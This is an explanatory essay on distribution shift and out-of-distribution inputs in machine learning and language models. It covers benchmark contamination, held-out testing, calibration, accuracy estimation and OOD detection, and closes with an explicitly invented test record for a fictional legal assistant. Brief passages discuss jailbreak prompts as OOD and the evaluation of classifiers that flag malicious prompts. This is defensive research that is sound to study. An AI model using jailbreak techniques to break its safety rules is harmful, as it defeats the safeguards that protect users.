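The examples of rising wages and a new loan policy come from *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). Real cases rarely involve only one kind of shift. If prices rise along with wages, a given income buys less, and people who earn it may default more often, in which case the covariate shift comes with a concept shift.

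Label shift usually changes p(y∣x) as well. Suppose 5% of past borrowers defaulted, and 60% of defaulters had missed a payment before, compared with 10% of everyone else. An applicant who has missed a payment then has a 24% chance of defaulting. If the overall default rate rises to 20% and the other two percentages stay the same, that chance rises to 60%. The bank's old classifier would underestimate the risk.

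The bank may also be unable to tell which shift it faces. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish covariate shift from label shift. The bank would have to wait to see who repays, or know something about why the applications changed.

The names for types of shift also vary. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of research on language processing, uses "label shift" for what appears in the table as concept shift. Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Anyone documenting a shift should therefore describe the change as well as name it.

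### An input whose density falls below a threshold

Those definitions compare whole sets of data. For a single input, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, give the usual definition. An input x is out-of-distribution (OOD) if

p_train(x) < λ

where p_train(x) is the density of the training distribution at x, roughly how common inputs like x were in training, and λ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. The bank might choose λ so that 99% of its past applications fall above it. An application from someone who earns a hundred times more than any past applicant would fall below it. So would 1% of the applications the bank trained on, so the label "OOD" depends partly on where the bank sets the threshold.

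The definition concerns only inputs, so it doesn't cover a pure concept shift. After the bank changes its loan policy, for example, the applications may look exactly as they did before.

An input can also be OOD without the model getting it wrong. *OODBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that about 35% of the OOD items led to hallucinations. Models also make mistakes on in-distribution inputs. For example, the bank's classifier will sometimes be wrong about an ordinary applicant.

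Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many methods for detecting OOD inputs instead measure the model's uncertainty, or how far an input is from the training data in the model's internal representation. For example, the classifier may be uncertain about an applicant with average income and average debts because the decision is close, even though this is one of the most common kinds of application.

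### Why the definition breaks down for language models

Applying the density definition requires knowing p_train. Pretraining, a language model's first and largest stage of training, uses an enormous collection of text that the developer usually keeps private. Song and colleagues observe that this data tends to be either inaccessible or too large to explore.

Wang, Hu and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for OOD test data for *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023). They settled for product reviews and medical diagnosis cases released in 2022, because ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021. They called these data "out-of-example", which is fair because ChatGPT had probably not seen those particular reviews, but a phone review from 2022 reads much like one from 2020. The review of language processing research calls such a case an "assumed shift", meaning that researchers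 suppose the test data differ from the training data without checking.

Publishing the data wouldn't remove the difficulty. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on such broad collections of web text has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. If a collection includes a little of almost everything, very few inputs are completely unlike it.

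Language models also go through several stages of training, each with different data. After pretraining, developers typically train the model on sample instructions with good answers, then on people's preferences between answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines OOD separately for each stage. A coding request in an unusual format may be ordinary compared with the pretraining data but OOD compared with the sample instructions. If the model fails on that request, the likely cause is trouble following the instruction, which teaching it more about programming wouldn't fix.

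They count an input as OOD overall if it is OOD for any stage that is "operationally relevant" to the task. Deciding which stages are relevant takes a lot of judgement, so two people could agree on whether the input is OOD for each stage and still disagree about the overall label.

### Test questions that leak into the training data

Developers could try to avoid the problem by writing test questions that the model has never seen. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that this is hard to guarantee. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. A semantic duplicate may have completely different wording, but a model that learns to solve it has learned to solve the test question.

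The search covered all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the pretraining data. Just converting that text into a searchable form took about two days on eight high-end processors. The search found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. At least 49.5% of the puzzles in a third test, ZebraLogic, appeared word for word in one of the later training sets, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

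The filters developers normally use mainly look for matching strings of text, so they would have missed most of these duplicates. Together, the filters Spiesberger's team tried removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Calling the MBPP result a leak seems harsh, because one exercise, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain several such functions. But for the same reason, MBPP should not be described as OOD for a model trained on a lot of Python.

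Training on duplicates of some test questions can also improve a model's scores on questions from the same test that have no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at about the rate they had found in real training data (4 items in 10,000). Scores on the test's other questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their experiments, such gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, which suggests that the models had learned what this kind of question looks like. This evidence is weak for MuSR, though, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test.

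A question that is new to current models may not be new to later ones. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of ObjectNet, whose creators took new photographs so that no existing model could have trained on them. Once the photographs are online, the developer of a later model may collect them for training data.

### Familiar words, unfamiliar task

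An input with ordinary wording can still ask for something new. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a legal query that combines an unfamiliar group of people, a recent guideline and a task format that the model hasn't seen. The model might be able to handle each part alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds new laws, dialects and software tools to the things that can shift, and treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution. By that standard, the distribution changes when a law firm starts requiring a citation for every sentence, even if the questions stay the same.

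Some of these changes do not appear in the input. The correct answer to "Can my employer enforce a non-compete clause?" changes when a legislature bans such clauses, even though the wording of the question stays the same. This is concept shift, and measuring the density of the question would not detect it.

Other changes are easier to see with a language model. The same insult should be labeled "negative" in a sentiment test and "positive" in a toxicity test. For an ordinary classifier, that change in the correct label would be a concept shift. A language model receives the instruction with the sentence, so the change of task appears in the input.

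Agents add a further complication because their actions affect what they read next. When an agent opens a file it wrote earlier, part of its input is its own output. The developer then has no fixed distribution of inputs to use for comparison.

### One question under four reference distributions

Casewright, the fictional legal assistant, illustrates how much depends on the comparison. Suppose a user asks it in Hmong whether a California landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting. Hmong is a low-resource language, meaning relatively little digital text exists in it.

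| Reference distribution | Who can examine it | Is the question OOD? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data of Harrow 3, the underlying model | Harrow 3's developer, at considerable expense | Hard to say. There is probably plenty of English text about deposits and some Hmong text, but very little about law in Hmong |
| Harrow 3's later training data | Harrow 3's developer, more easily | Probably, if nearly all the sample instructions are in English |
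| Casewright's test set | Casewright, and anyone it shows the test to | Yes: the test included only English |
| A customer's past requests | That customer, and Casewright if it keeps records | No for a legal aid office that serves Hmong families; yes for a firm whose clients all write in English |

The four answers are useful for identifying different problems. If the pretraining data contain very little legal text in Hmong, the model may get legal terms wrong. If only the later training data lack Hmong, the model may know the law but reply in English. If the test set has no Hmong, nobody has measured how often the model is wrong in Hmong. The legal aid office is in the worst position because nobody has tested the model on the office's most ordinary requests.

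A statement that an input is OOD should therefore name the reference distribution and explain how anyone knows the input falls outside it. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part is available, and unobservable if there is no sample. They say the pretraining data of proprietary language models often fall into the last two categories.

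### Typos in a model that had never seen one

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem by training their own small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. Since GPT-4 rarely misspells anything, they expected the stories to contain essentially no typos, so any typo would be OOD by construction. Their model had 25 million parameters and read text one character at a time, whereas most language models read text in larger chunks, and a typo can change how a word is split into those chunks.

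They then chose a share of the words in stories that the model hadn't trained on and added one typo to each, by swapping two letters, hitting a neighbouring key or changing the capitals. To see how the model handled the altered text, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a list of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. When every word had a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more features than it did for clean text.

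They combined two signs of strangeness into an "energy score":

F(a) = ‖a − â‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here, a is the model's internal activity, â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and s is the median reconstruction error on training text. For each feature i, zᵢ is its strength and pᵢ is how often it occurs in training text. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activity poorly or when rare features are active. A feature that occurs half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that occurs 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

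| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| TinyStories, no typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| TinyStories, typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

With a threshold two standard deviations above the average for normal text, the energy score correctly classified 97.7% of clean samples and 99.8% of samples with typos in 80% of their words. It was less reliable when only 20% of the words had typos. At that level, the energy score and two established measures of how unusual an input is had almost no correlation with one another (below 0.09 in every case). So even when researchers know the reference distribution, which texts are furthest from it can depend on the measure.

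This experiment is good evidence that the energy score responds to a real shift, because the researchers knew which texts were OOD before they calculated it. It is much weaker evidence about a deployed model. When they repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, the scores for clean and misspelled stories overlapped more. They suggest that typos are "less OOD" for Llama because it probably saw many in training, which is plausible, but they couldn't check its training data.

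Typos also made Llama less accurate on exam questions, but if Llama has seen plenty of typos, it's less likely that it failed because the questions were OOD. A typo can also remove information from a question or break a word into unfamiliar chunks. The small model avoided this second problem because it read text one character at a time.

Suresh and colleagues go further and describe successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) as OOD, citing the extra features that these prompts activate. In the TinyStories experiment, they knew that the text was OOD and tested whether the score reflected this. With jailbreaks, the extra features are the main evidence that the prompts are OOD, so they can't also confirm that the measure works.

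### "Outside the tested range" as an alternative

Given these problems, developers could drop "OOD" from their documentation and write "outside the tested range" instead. Casewright doesn't know what Harrow 3 read in pretraining, but it knows which 600 requests it used in its test. Users can understand "outside the tested range" without learning statistics, and the phrase fits the advice of Yu and colleagues, who argue that because no model handles every kind of shift, it is more practical to identify the inputs for which a given model is safe or risky.

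The main objection is that distance from the training data helps to explain errors, and a list of tests doesn't. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, estimated this distance with perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ∣u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a text doesn't score higher just for being long. For OLMo models, whose training data are public, Haller's team confirmed that texts with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences rarer in the data.

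They then trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activity. The classifiers worked well on ordinary statements but got worse as typos, odd word order or translation raised the statements' perplexity. This pattern held for every model family and dataset they tried, which supports the idea that models handle a fact less reliably when its wording is less familiar.

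This does not yet predict wrong answers, because the classifiers measured internal activity. The amount of training data on each topic also didn't explain why some topics, such as marketing and sociology, held up better than others, such as history. Perplexity also mostly reflects wording, so a question in plain English about a law passed last week will have low perplexity, even though a model without a search tool may well get it wrong.

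"Outside the tested range" is also hard to apply, because every new request differs from the tested ones in some way. If Casewright tested questions about deposits in Fresno, those tests probably cover a question about deposits in Sacramento, but they don't cover one written in Hmong. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and the need for this same judgement made "OOD" hard to apply. The tested range is another reference distribution, with the great advantage that the developer can look at it.

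For most documentation, it is better to state the tested range as a fact and the distance from the training data as an estimate. The tested range belongs in the fields for the boundary and for what nobody has tested. The distance belongs under the suspected cause, with the reference distribution and how it was measured, and can help a developer decide which gap to test first. Casewright could replace a warning that it "underperforms on out-of-distribution data" with: "We tested 600 requests in English and none in Hmong. Harrow 3's developer tells us that its later training data contain almost no Hmong, so expect more errors and have a Hmong-speaking lawyer check the answer."

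## How can behaviour under a shift in inputs be tested and recorded?

Casewright has to define the shift in inputs, collect inputs that show it, and decide what to measure before it can replace its warning about Hmong with a failure rate.

A developer can set aside a random part of the data for an ordinary test, but for a shift test someone has to decide how the test inputs should differ from the rest. Yu and colleagues list the common choices for pictures, such as changing the style or background, moving the camera, adding noise, or altering the mix of demographic groups. Most datasets contain only one kind of shift, so a good result on one dataset is little evidence of how a model will handle other kinds.

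Testers can also generate artificial data, so that they know exactly what changed. In an example from the same survey, a number E differs between environments. X₁ is random with a standard deviation of E, Y is X₁ plus noise with the same standard deviation, and X₂ is Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best straight line for predicting Y from X₁ has a slope of 1 in every environment. The best line for predicting Y from X₂ alone has a slope of 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E is 1 and 0.95 when E is 3. A model that learned to rely on X₂ in one of these environments would make systematic errors in the other. X₂ has a spurious correlation with Y, meaning one that helps with prediction in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

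### Holding out a whole source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows how much a test result can depend on where the test data come from. The paper studies classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag malicious prompts. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and tested the classifiers in two ways. The ordinary test used new prompts from the datasets used for training. For the other test, Fomin trained a classifier on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset in turn.

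The main measure is AUC, the area under a curve. The classifier gives each prompt a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which prompts are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious prompts but also flags more harmless ones. The curve plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

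With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.997 on the ordinary test and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The classifier therefore ranked about 3 in 1,000 pairs wrongly on the first and 88 in 1,000 on the second. On the six datasets that allowed a direct comparison, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points. On one of the six, a set of ordinary business emails from the energy company Enron, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had seen no Enron emails in training. The classifier did worst on a dataset of harmful requests, catching only 42.8% of them.

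A likely reason for the gap is that the classifiers partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often give the right answer by recognising a prompt's source instead of judging its content. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to act as such shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, so he doesn't claim that these features caused the gap.

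The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from a different classifier for each missing dataset. If those scores aren't comparable across classifiers, pooling alone could lower the AUC. But the drops in accuracy on individual datasets don't depend on pooling, and they support the same conclusion.

An AUC also doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. On unseen datasets, a threshold of 0.5 caught 69.7% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. Raising it to 0.9 reduced these figures to 64.7% and 3.7%. A company that expects a million harmless prompts a day would need the false-positive rate at each threshold to estimate how many customers would be affected.

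Results for one model may not hold for another. The classifier caught 98.9% of one unseen dataset when it used Llama's activity, but a classifier built on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of it. Fomin notes that the gap could be larger in real use than in the test if the datasets resemble one another, and that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the classifier.

Casewright can hold out a source of data from its own work, even though it can't retrain Harrow 3 with some of the training data left out. If it improves its system prompt by studying requests from nine law firms, it should test the new prompt on requests from a tenth firm. Otherwise, the prompt may suit only the habits of those nine firms.

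### Measuring against severity

Testers can find out whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point by making the shift stronger in steps and plotting accuracy at each one. A test at a single level can't show this. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of degraded photographs, has five levels of each type of damage, such as blur. Suresh and colleagues similarly varied the share of words with typos in their stories.

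Researchers have to estimate the size of natural shifts, because these don't come in graded steps. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained a small model to distinguish new data from training data, and used its average confidence that the new data were new as the severity score. A score of 0.5 means that the model couldn't distinguish them, and 1 means that it always could. This method works for any kind of data, but the small model might rely on a harmless difference, such as a new image format, so a high score doesn't show that the new data are difficult.

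In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was to a language model by asking it the question 12 times before finetuning and counting the wrong answers. This measure doesn't require access to the pretraining data. It is a reasonable way to study what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but using it to show that a model is less accurate on unfamiliar questions would be circular, because it defines unfamiliarity by the number of wrong answers.

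### The worst group and the average

Some shifts change only how common each group is. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) studied classifiers that were trained on data typically split 90% to 10% between a majority and a minority group, then tested on an even mixture. If a classifier is right on 96% of the majority and 56% of the minority, its accuracy on data like its training data is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 56 = 92%. On the even mixture it is 76%, although its accuracy on each group is unchanged. Someone who knows the accuracy on both groups can calculate the overall accuracy for any mixture of them, which is impossible from the 92% alone.

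Gaps of this size occur in practice. In Waterbirds, a standard test, a classifier must tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds appear against water. A classifier can do well on average by using the background. Kumar (2026) reports in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that a classifier trained in the ordinary way had an accuracy of 57.3% on the worst group.

Kumar also found a way to identify many of the affected training pictures without knowing the groups. After training, the method alters every picture in the same way and records which predictions change. Predictions change much more often for pictures that break the usual pattern, because the classifier had fitted those pictures individually. Giving these pictures more weight when retraining the classifier raised accuracy on the worst group to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the researcher knew the true groups.

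Worst-group accuracy figures are often unreliable because the groups are small. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups had only two examples each. If a model classifies both correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy on that group runs from 34% to 100%. The study's corrected models usually did worse on the final test than on the data used to choose among them.

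Picking out the group with the lowest measured accuracy from many also exaggerates how badly the model does on that group. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and a developer tests 50 examples from each. The lowest result will probably be in the low 80s by chance alone. The developer should therefore test the apparent worst group again on new examples before publishing its accuracy.

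With language models, it is often unclear what the groups should be. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, grouped questions automatically, putting two together if a model's predictions on them were similar. They did this for 19 benchmarks and 36 models. They then calculated a score from 0 to 1, called Harmony, which is higher when a model's performance is more even across the groups. When they removed near-duplicate questions from benchmarks with low scores, such as PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, the models' overall accuracy shifted significantly.

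Harmony is a useful warning that an average may mislead, but it can't replace the group results. It measures each group's distance from the average relative to the typical gap between groups. By its formula, five groups of equal size with accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% score about 0.87, while groups at 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72% score about 0.95. The difference between those two models would matter much more to a hospital than their similar scores suggest.

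### Calibration and declining to answer

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the answers in which it has 80% confidence. To measure this, testers sort the answers into bands by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 English answers and 100 Hmong answers, all with 90% confidence, and gets 90 and 60 right. Its calibration error is 0 in English and 30 percentage points in Hmong. A user who had learned to trust its confidence in English would be badly misled in Hmong.

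Developers can adjust a model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data, but the match may not hold when the inputs shift. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) notes that confidence-based estimates of accuracy often fail under large shifts. Developers therefore need to measure calibration separately at each level of shift severity.

A model can also decline to answer or ask for more information. Whether it should do so depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is over 80%. An AI legal assistant might need a much higher cutoff.

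A developer should report refusals as well as failures at each level of severity of the shift. If a model answers fewer requests as the shift gets stronger but stays accurate on the rest, users lose convenience but can still rely on its answers. If it answers as many as before but gets more of them wrong, users get no warning that it is failing.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

All these measurements require someone to judge the answers, and hiring that person is expensive for Hmong legal questions, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs.

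One method starts from a pattern that Miller and colleagues reported in 2021, called accuracy-on-the-line. They tested many image classifiers on familiar data and on shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a straight line after a probit transformation. The probit, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The line is

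Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

where a is the slope and b is the intercept. Suppose a is 0.8, b is −0.3, and a model is 90% accurate on familiar data. The probit of 90% is 1.28. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.03, and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.73. Converting back gives about 77%. A better model, with 95% on familiar data, would get about 85% on the shifted data.

To find the line this way, researchers need correct answers for the shifted data, which they were trying to do without. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided this by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same prediction, whether right or wrong. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit a line to several models' agreement rates on both sets of inputs, then use it to estimate each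 model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the familiar data.

If the agreement rates don't form a line, the developer can tell that the accuracies probably don't either. This happened with Camelyon17, where the shift is between tissue images from different groups of hospitals. Where the linear pattern held, the estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy on average.

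Small differences between the lines can still matter. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of a well-known image test, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For a model with 90% accuracy on the original test, the accuracy line gives 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line gives 80%.

The method is harder to use with language models because it needs models that make different mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* examined hundreds of versions of the small language models GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, trained further to classify text or find answers in a passage. Versions that differed only in the order or selection of this further training data agreed too often on shifted inputs. The method worked best when each version began with a different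 random final layer. On questions about Reddit posts, the estimates from these versions were off by an average of 3.5% of the true value, compared with 9.6% when only the order of the data differed.

Casewright can't replace the final layer of Harrow 3. It could compare Harrow 3 with other companies' models, and the same paper found that mixing different base models worked on its language tasks. But those tasks had short answers that software could easily compare. Legal advice is harder to compare, because two pages can agree on the law and differ in every sentence, or use the same words and cite different cases.

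### When models share a shortcut

Agreement between models is a poor sign of accuracy when they rely on the same spurious correlation. For example, two classifiers might each get 57 of 100 pictures of water birds on land right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 51 pictures. But if both rely mainly on the background, they might make 40 of their 43 mistakes on the same pictures. They would then agree on 94, and an accuracy estimate based on agreement would be much too high.

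Liang and colleagues found this pattern after training 500 classifiers for each of several datasets. Agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation, but when there was one, agreement was consistently too high, and the relation between accuracy on the majority and minority groups was curved even on the probit scale. The curve became more pronounced when they strengthened the spurious correlation in a controlled experiment, keeping the amount of training data the same. For some models, higher accuracy on the majority group went with lower accuracy on the minority group, so choosing the model with the best average accuracy could have lowered accuracy on the minority group.

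Similar shortcuts exist in text. In MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "not" often appear in contradictions. Two models that have both learned this shortcut will agree on the wrong answer for many sentences that contain "not" but don't contradict the other sentence.

In *ODP-Bench*, the broadest comparison of such methods, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy on the shifted data. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a reversed order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7. The table includes the agreement method and a simpler one that counts the predictions with confidence above a threshold.

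| Dataset | What shifts | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to pictures | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| CivilComments | Demographic groups mentioned in online comments | 0.82 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Amazon | Writers of product reviews | 0.81 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Waterbirds | Background of bird pictures | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1 |
| CelebA | Sex of people with blond hair | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0 |
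| CheXpert | Demographic groups in chest X-rays | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |

The methods did well on artificial damage, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them, but often failed on natural shifts. They did worst on the three datasets with a strong spurious correlation (Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert). In CelebA, for example, classifiers had learned to associate blond hair with women, and confidently misclassified blond men. To check that small groups weren't the problem, Yu and colleagues also tested five methods on single categories of pictures without a strong spurious correlation, and the methods worked much better.

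The results on the two text datasets are mildly encouraging, but two datasets are too few to support a general conclusion, and both involve classification. A good rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A method could rank 30 models perfectly even if every estimate were 20 percentage points too high, which would be good enough for choosing a model but not for publishing a failure rate. One method, which checks whether predictions stay the same after small changes to a picture, became less effective as the images became more damaged. Such an estimate can help a developer decide where to test first, but someone still has to mark a sample of answers.

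### Detecting unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual each input is and flags inputs that score above a threshold. It can miss an unusual input or raise a false alarm about an ordinary one. Researchers usually report an AUC or the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of unusual inputs.

A detector with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because most inputs are ordinary. For example, if 100 of 10,000 requests are unusual, a detector that catches 95% of them with a 5% false alarm rate flags 95 unusual requests and 495 ordinary ones. Only 16% of its alarms are correct.

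Detectors that rely on a classifier's internal features can't avoid some of these errors. Li and colleagues point out that the classifier learned those features only to tell familiar categories apart, so it may have ignored whatever distinguishes a new kind of input. The best way to measure distance also depends on which unusual inputs will arrive, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that even a perfect OOD detector would block some correct answers and let some errors through, because models get some OOD inputs right and some in-distribution inputs wrong. The detector would block no correct answers if every OOD input belonged to a category the classifier has no label for, since the classifier would get them all wrong.

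Suppose Casewright receives 900 requests in English and 100 in Hmong, and Harrow 3 invents a case in 54 of the English answers and 31 of the Hmong ones. A detector that flagged every Hmong request and nothing else would catch 31 of the 85 failures, or 36%. It would also block 69 answers without an invented case. Looking up every citation would be a much more effective way to catch invented cases than detecting the language.

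A detector also can't show users how the model will fail. The model might give a wrong answer, use the wrong language, or reply that it doesn't know.

### What models fall back on

Many researchers expected neural networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and to be confidently wrong. In 2023, Kang and colleagues found a more regular pattern in image classifiers and a small text classifier. As inputs moved further from the training data, predictions tended towards one constant value. This was often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input at all:

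c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data, and L is the penalty for predicting c. For a typical classifier, c* is the share of each category in that data.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the signal from an unfamiliar input, which shrinks from layer to layer because the input mostly lacks the patterns that the network's later layers respond to. The output then depends mainly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input, and these add up to something close to c*. The pattern had exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and the researchers couldn't say exactly when it would hold.

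Kang and colleagues describe this fallback as cautious, but whether it is safe depends on the use. Suppose 5% of a bank's past borrowers defaulted. Given a very strange application, its classifier might estimate a default risk of about 5%, which would seem to justify approving the loan. They showed that developers can choose a better fallback by giving the network an option to decline to answer. Their scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess scores −3.5 points on average, so declining is the best choice if the network must respond to every input in the same way.

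Language models behave similarly, though their fallback depends on a later stage of training. In the 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. The first learned from the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second learned to answer "I don't know" to questions that had been unfamiliar before this training, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and how often it gave that answer didn't depend on a question's familiarity.

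This is good evidence of cause, because the versions differed only in how the researchers labelled the training examples. A model trained to give detailed answers about things it doesn't know learns to produce plausible details. A developer can therefore influence whether this kind of failure is silent or visible. But the experiment used short questions and one fairly small model. Integrators also usually can't inspect a commercial model's training examples to predict what it will do.

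Larger models may fail less visibly. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested models by having them complete lists of facts about people who didn't exist, such as 25 manga by an invented artist. Among the Pythia models, those with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers and otherwise often repeated themselves. Larger ones invented more than 30%, and none indicated that the artist was unfamiliar. A list of 20 plausible invented titles is probably harder for a reader to notice than one title repeated 20 times. Having the models choose words more randomly, as is common, reduced the repetition but increased the number of invented facts.

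These prompts push the models to answer, since "the following 25 manga" implies that the manga exist. But the models kept inventing answers when Ivgi and colleagues tried removing the number and showing examples of how to decline. One exception was the version of Llama 3 70B trained to follow instructions, which more often stopped early or changed the subject. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

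*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) partly explains why a model answers some questions and declines others. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. By altering these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Language models can therefore have something like a switch between declining and answering, and a model may invent an answer when the switch is in the wrong position. It is not known whether the same switch operates when a familiar question is asked in an unfamiliar language, so a developer has to test that directly.

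### A record of one shift

The following record is invented, like the rest of Casewright's documentation. It supplements the September entry on nonexistent court decisions.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Shift | From English to Hmong, in requests for precedent on US state law |
| Reference distribution | The 600 English requests in Casewright's July 2026 sample |
| Configuration | Harrow 3, version of 2 September 2026, in Casewright's chat window; system prompt 12; default settings; case search off |
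| Construction | A random 200 of the 600 requests. Two Hmong-speaking lawyers rewrote each one at three levels of severity |
| Severity levels | 0: all in English. 1: facts in Hmong, legal question in English. 2: all in Hmong except legal terms. 3: all in Hmong |
| Answers citing a nonexistent decision | Level 0: 12 of 200 (6.0%, 95% Wilson interval 3.5% to 10.2%). Level 1: 18 (9.0%, 5.8% to 13.8%). Level 2: 34 (17.0%, 12.4% to 22.8%). Level 3: 62 (31.0%, 25.0% to 37.7%) |
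| Requests where the model declined to cite a case or asked a question | 16, 18, 20 and 14 of 200, at levels 0 to 3 |
| Calibration, among answers that cited a case | The model's average stated confidence that all its cases were real was 93%, 92%, 91% and 90%. The share of answers in which they were real was 93%, 90%, 81% and 67% |
| Worst group | Family law at level 3: 27 of 60 (45.0%, interval 33.1% to 57.5%), against 17 of 60 for employment and 18 of 80 for housing. Not yet repeated on new requests |
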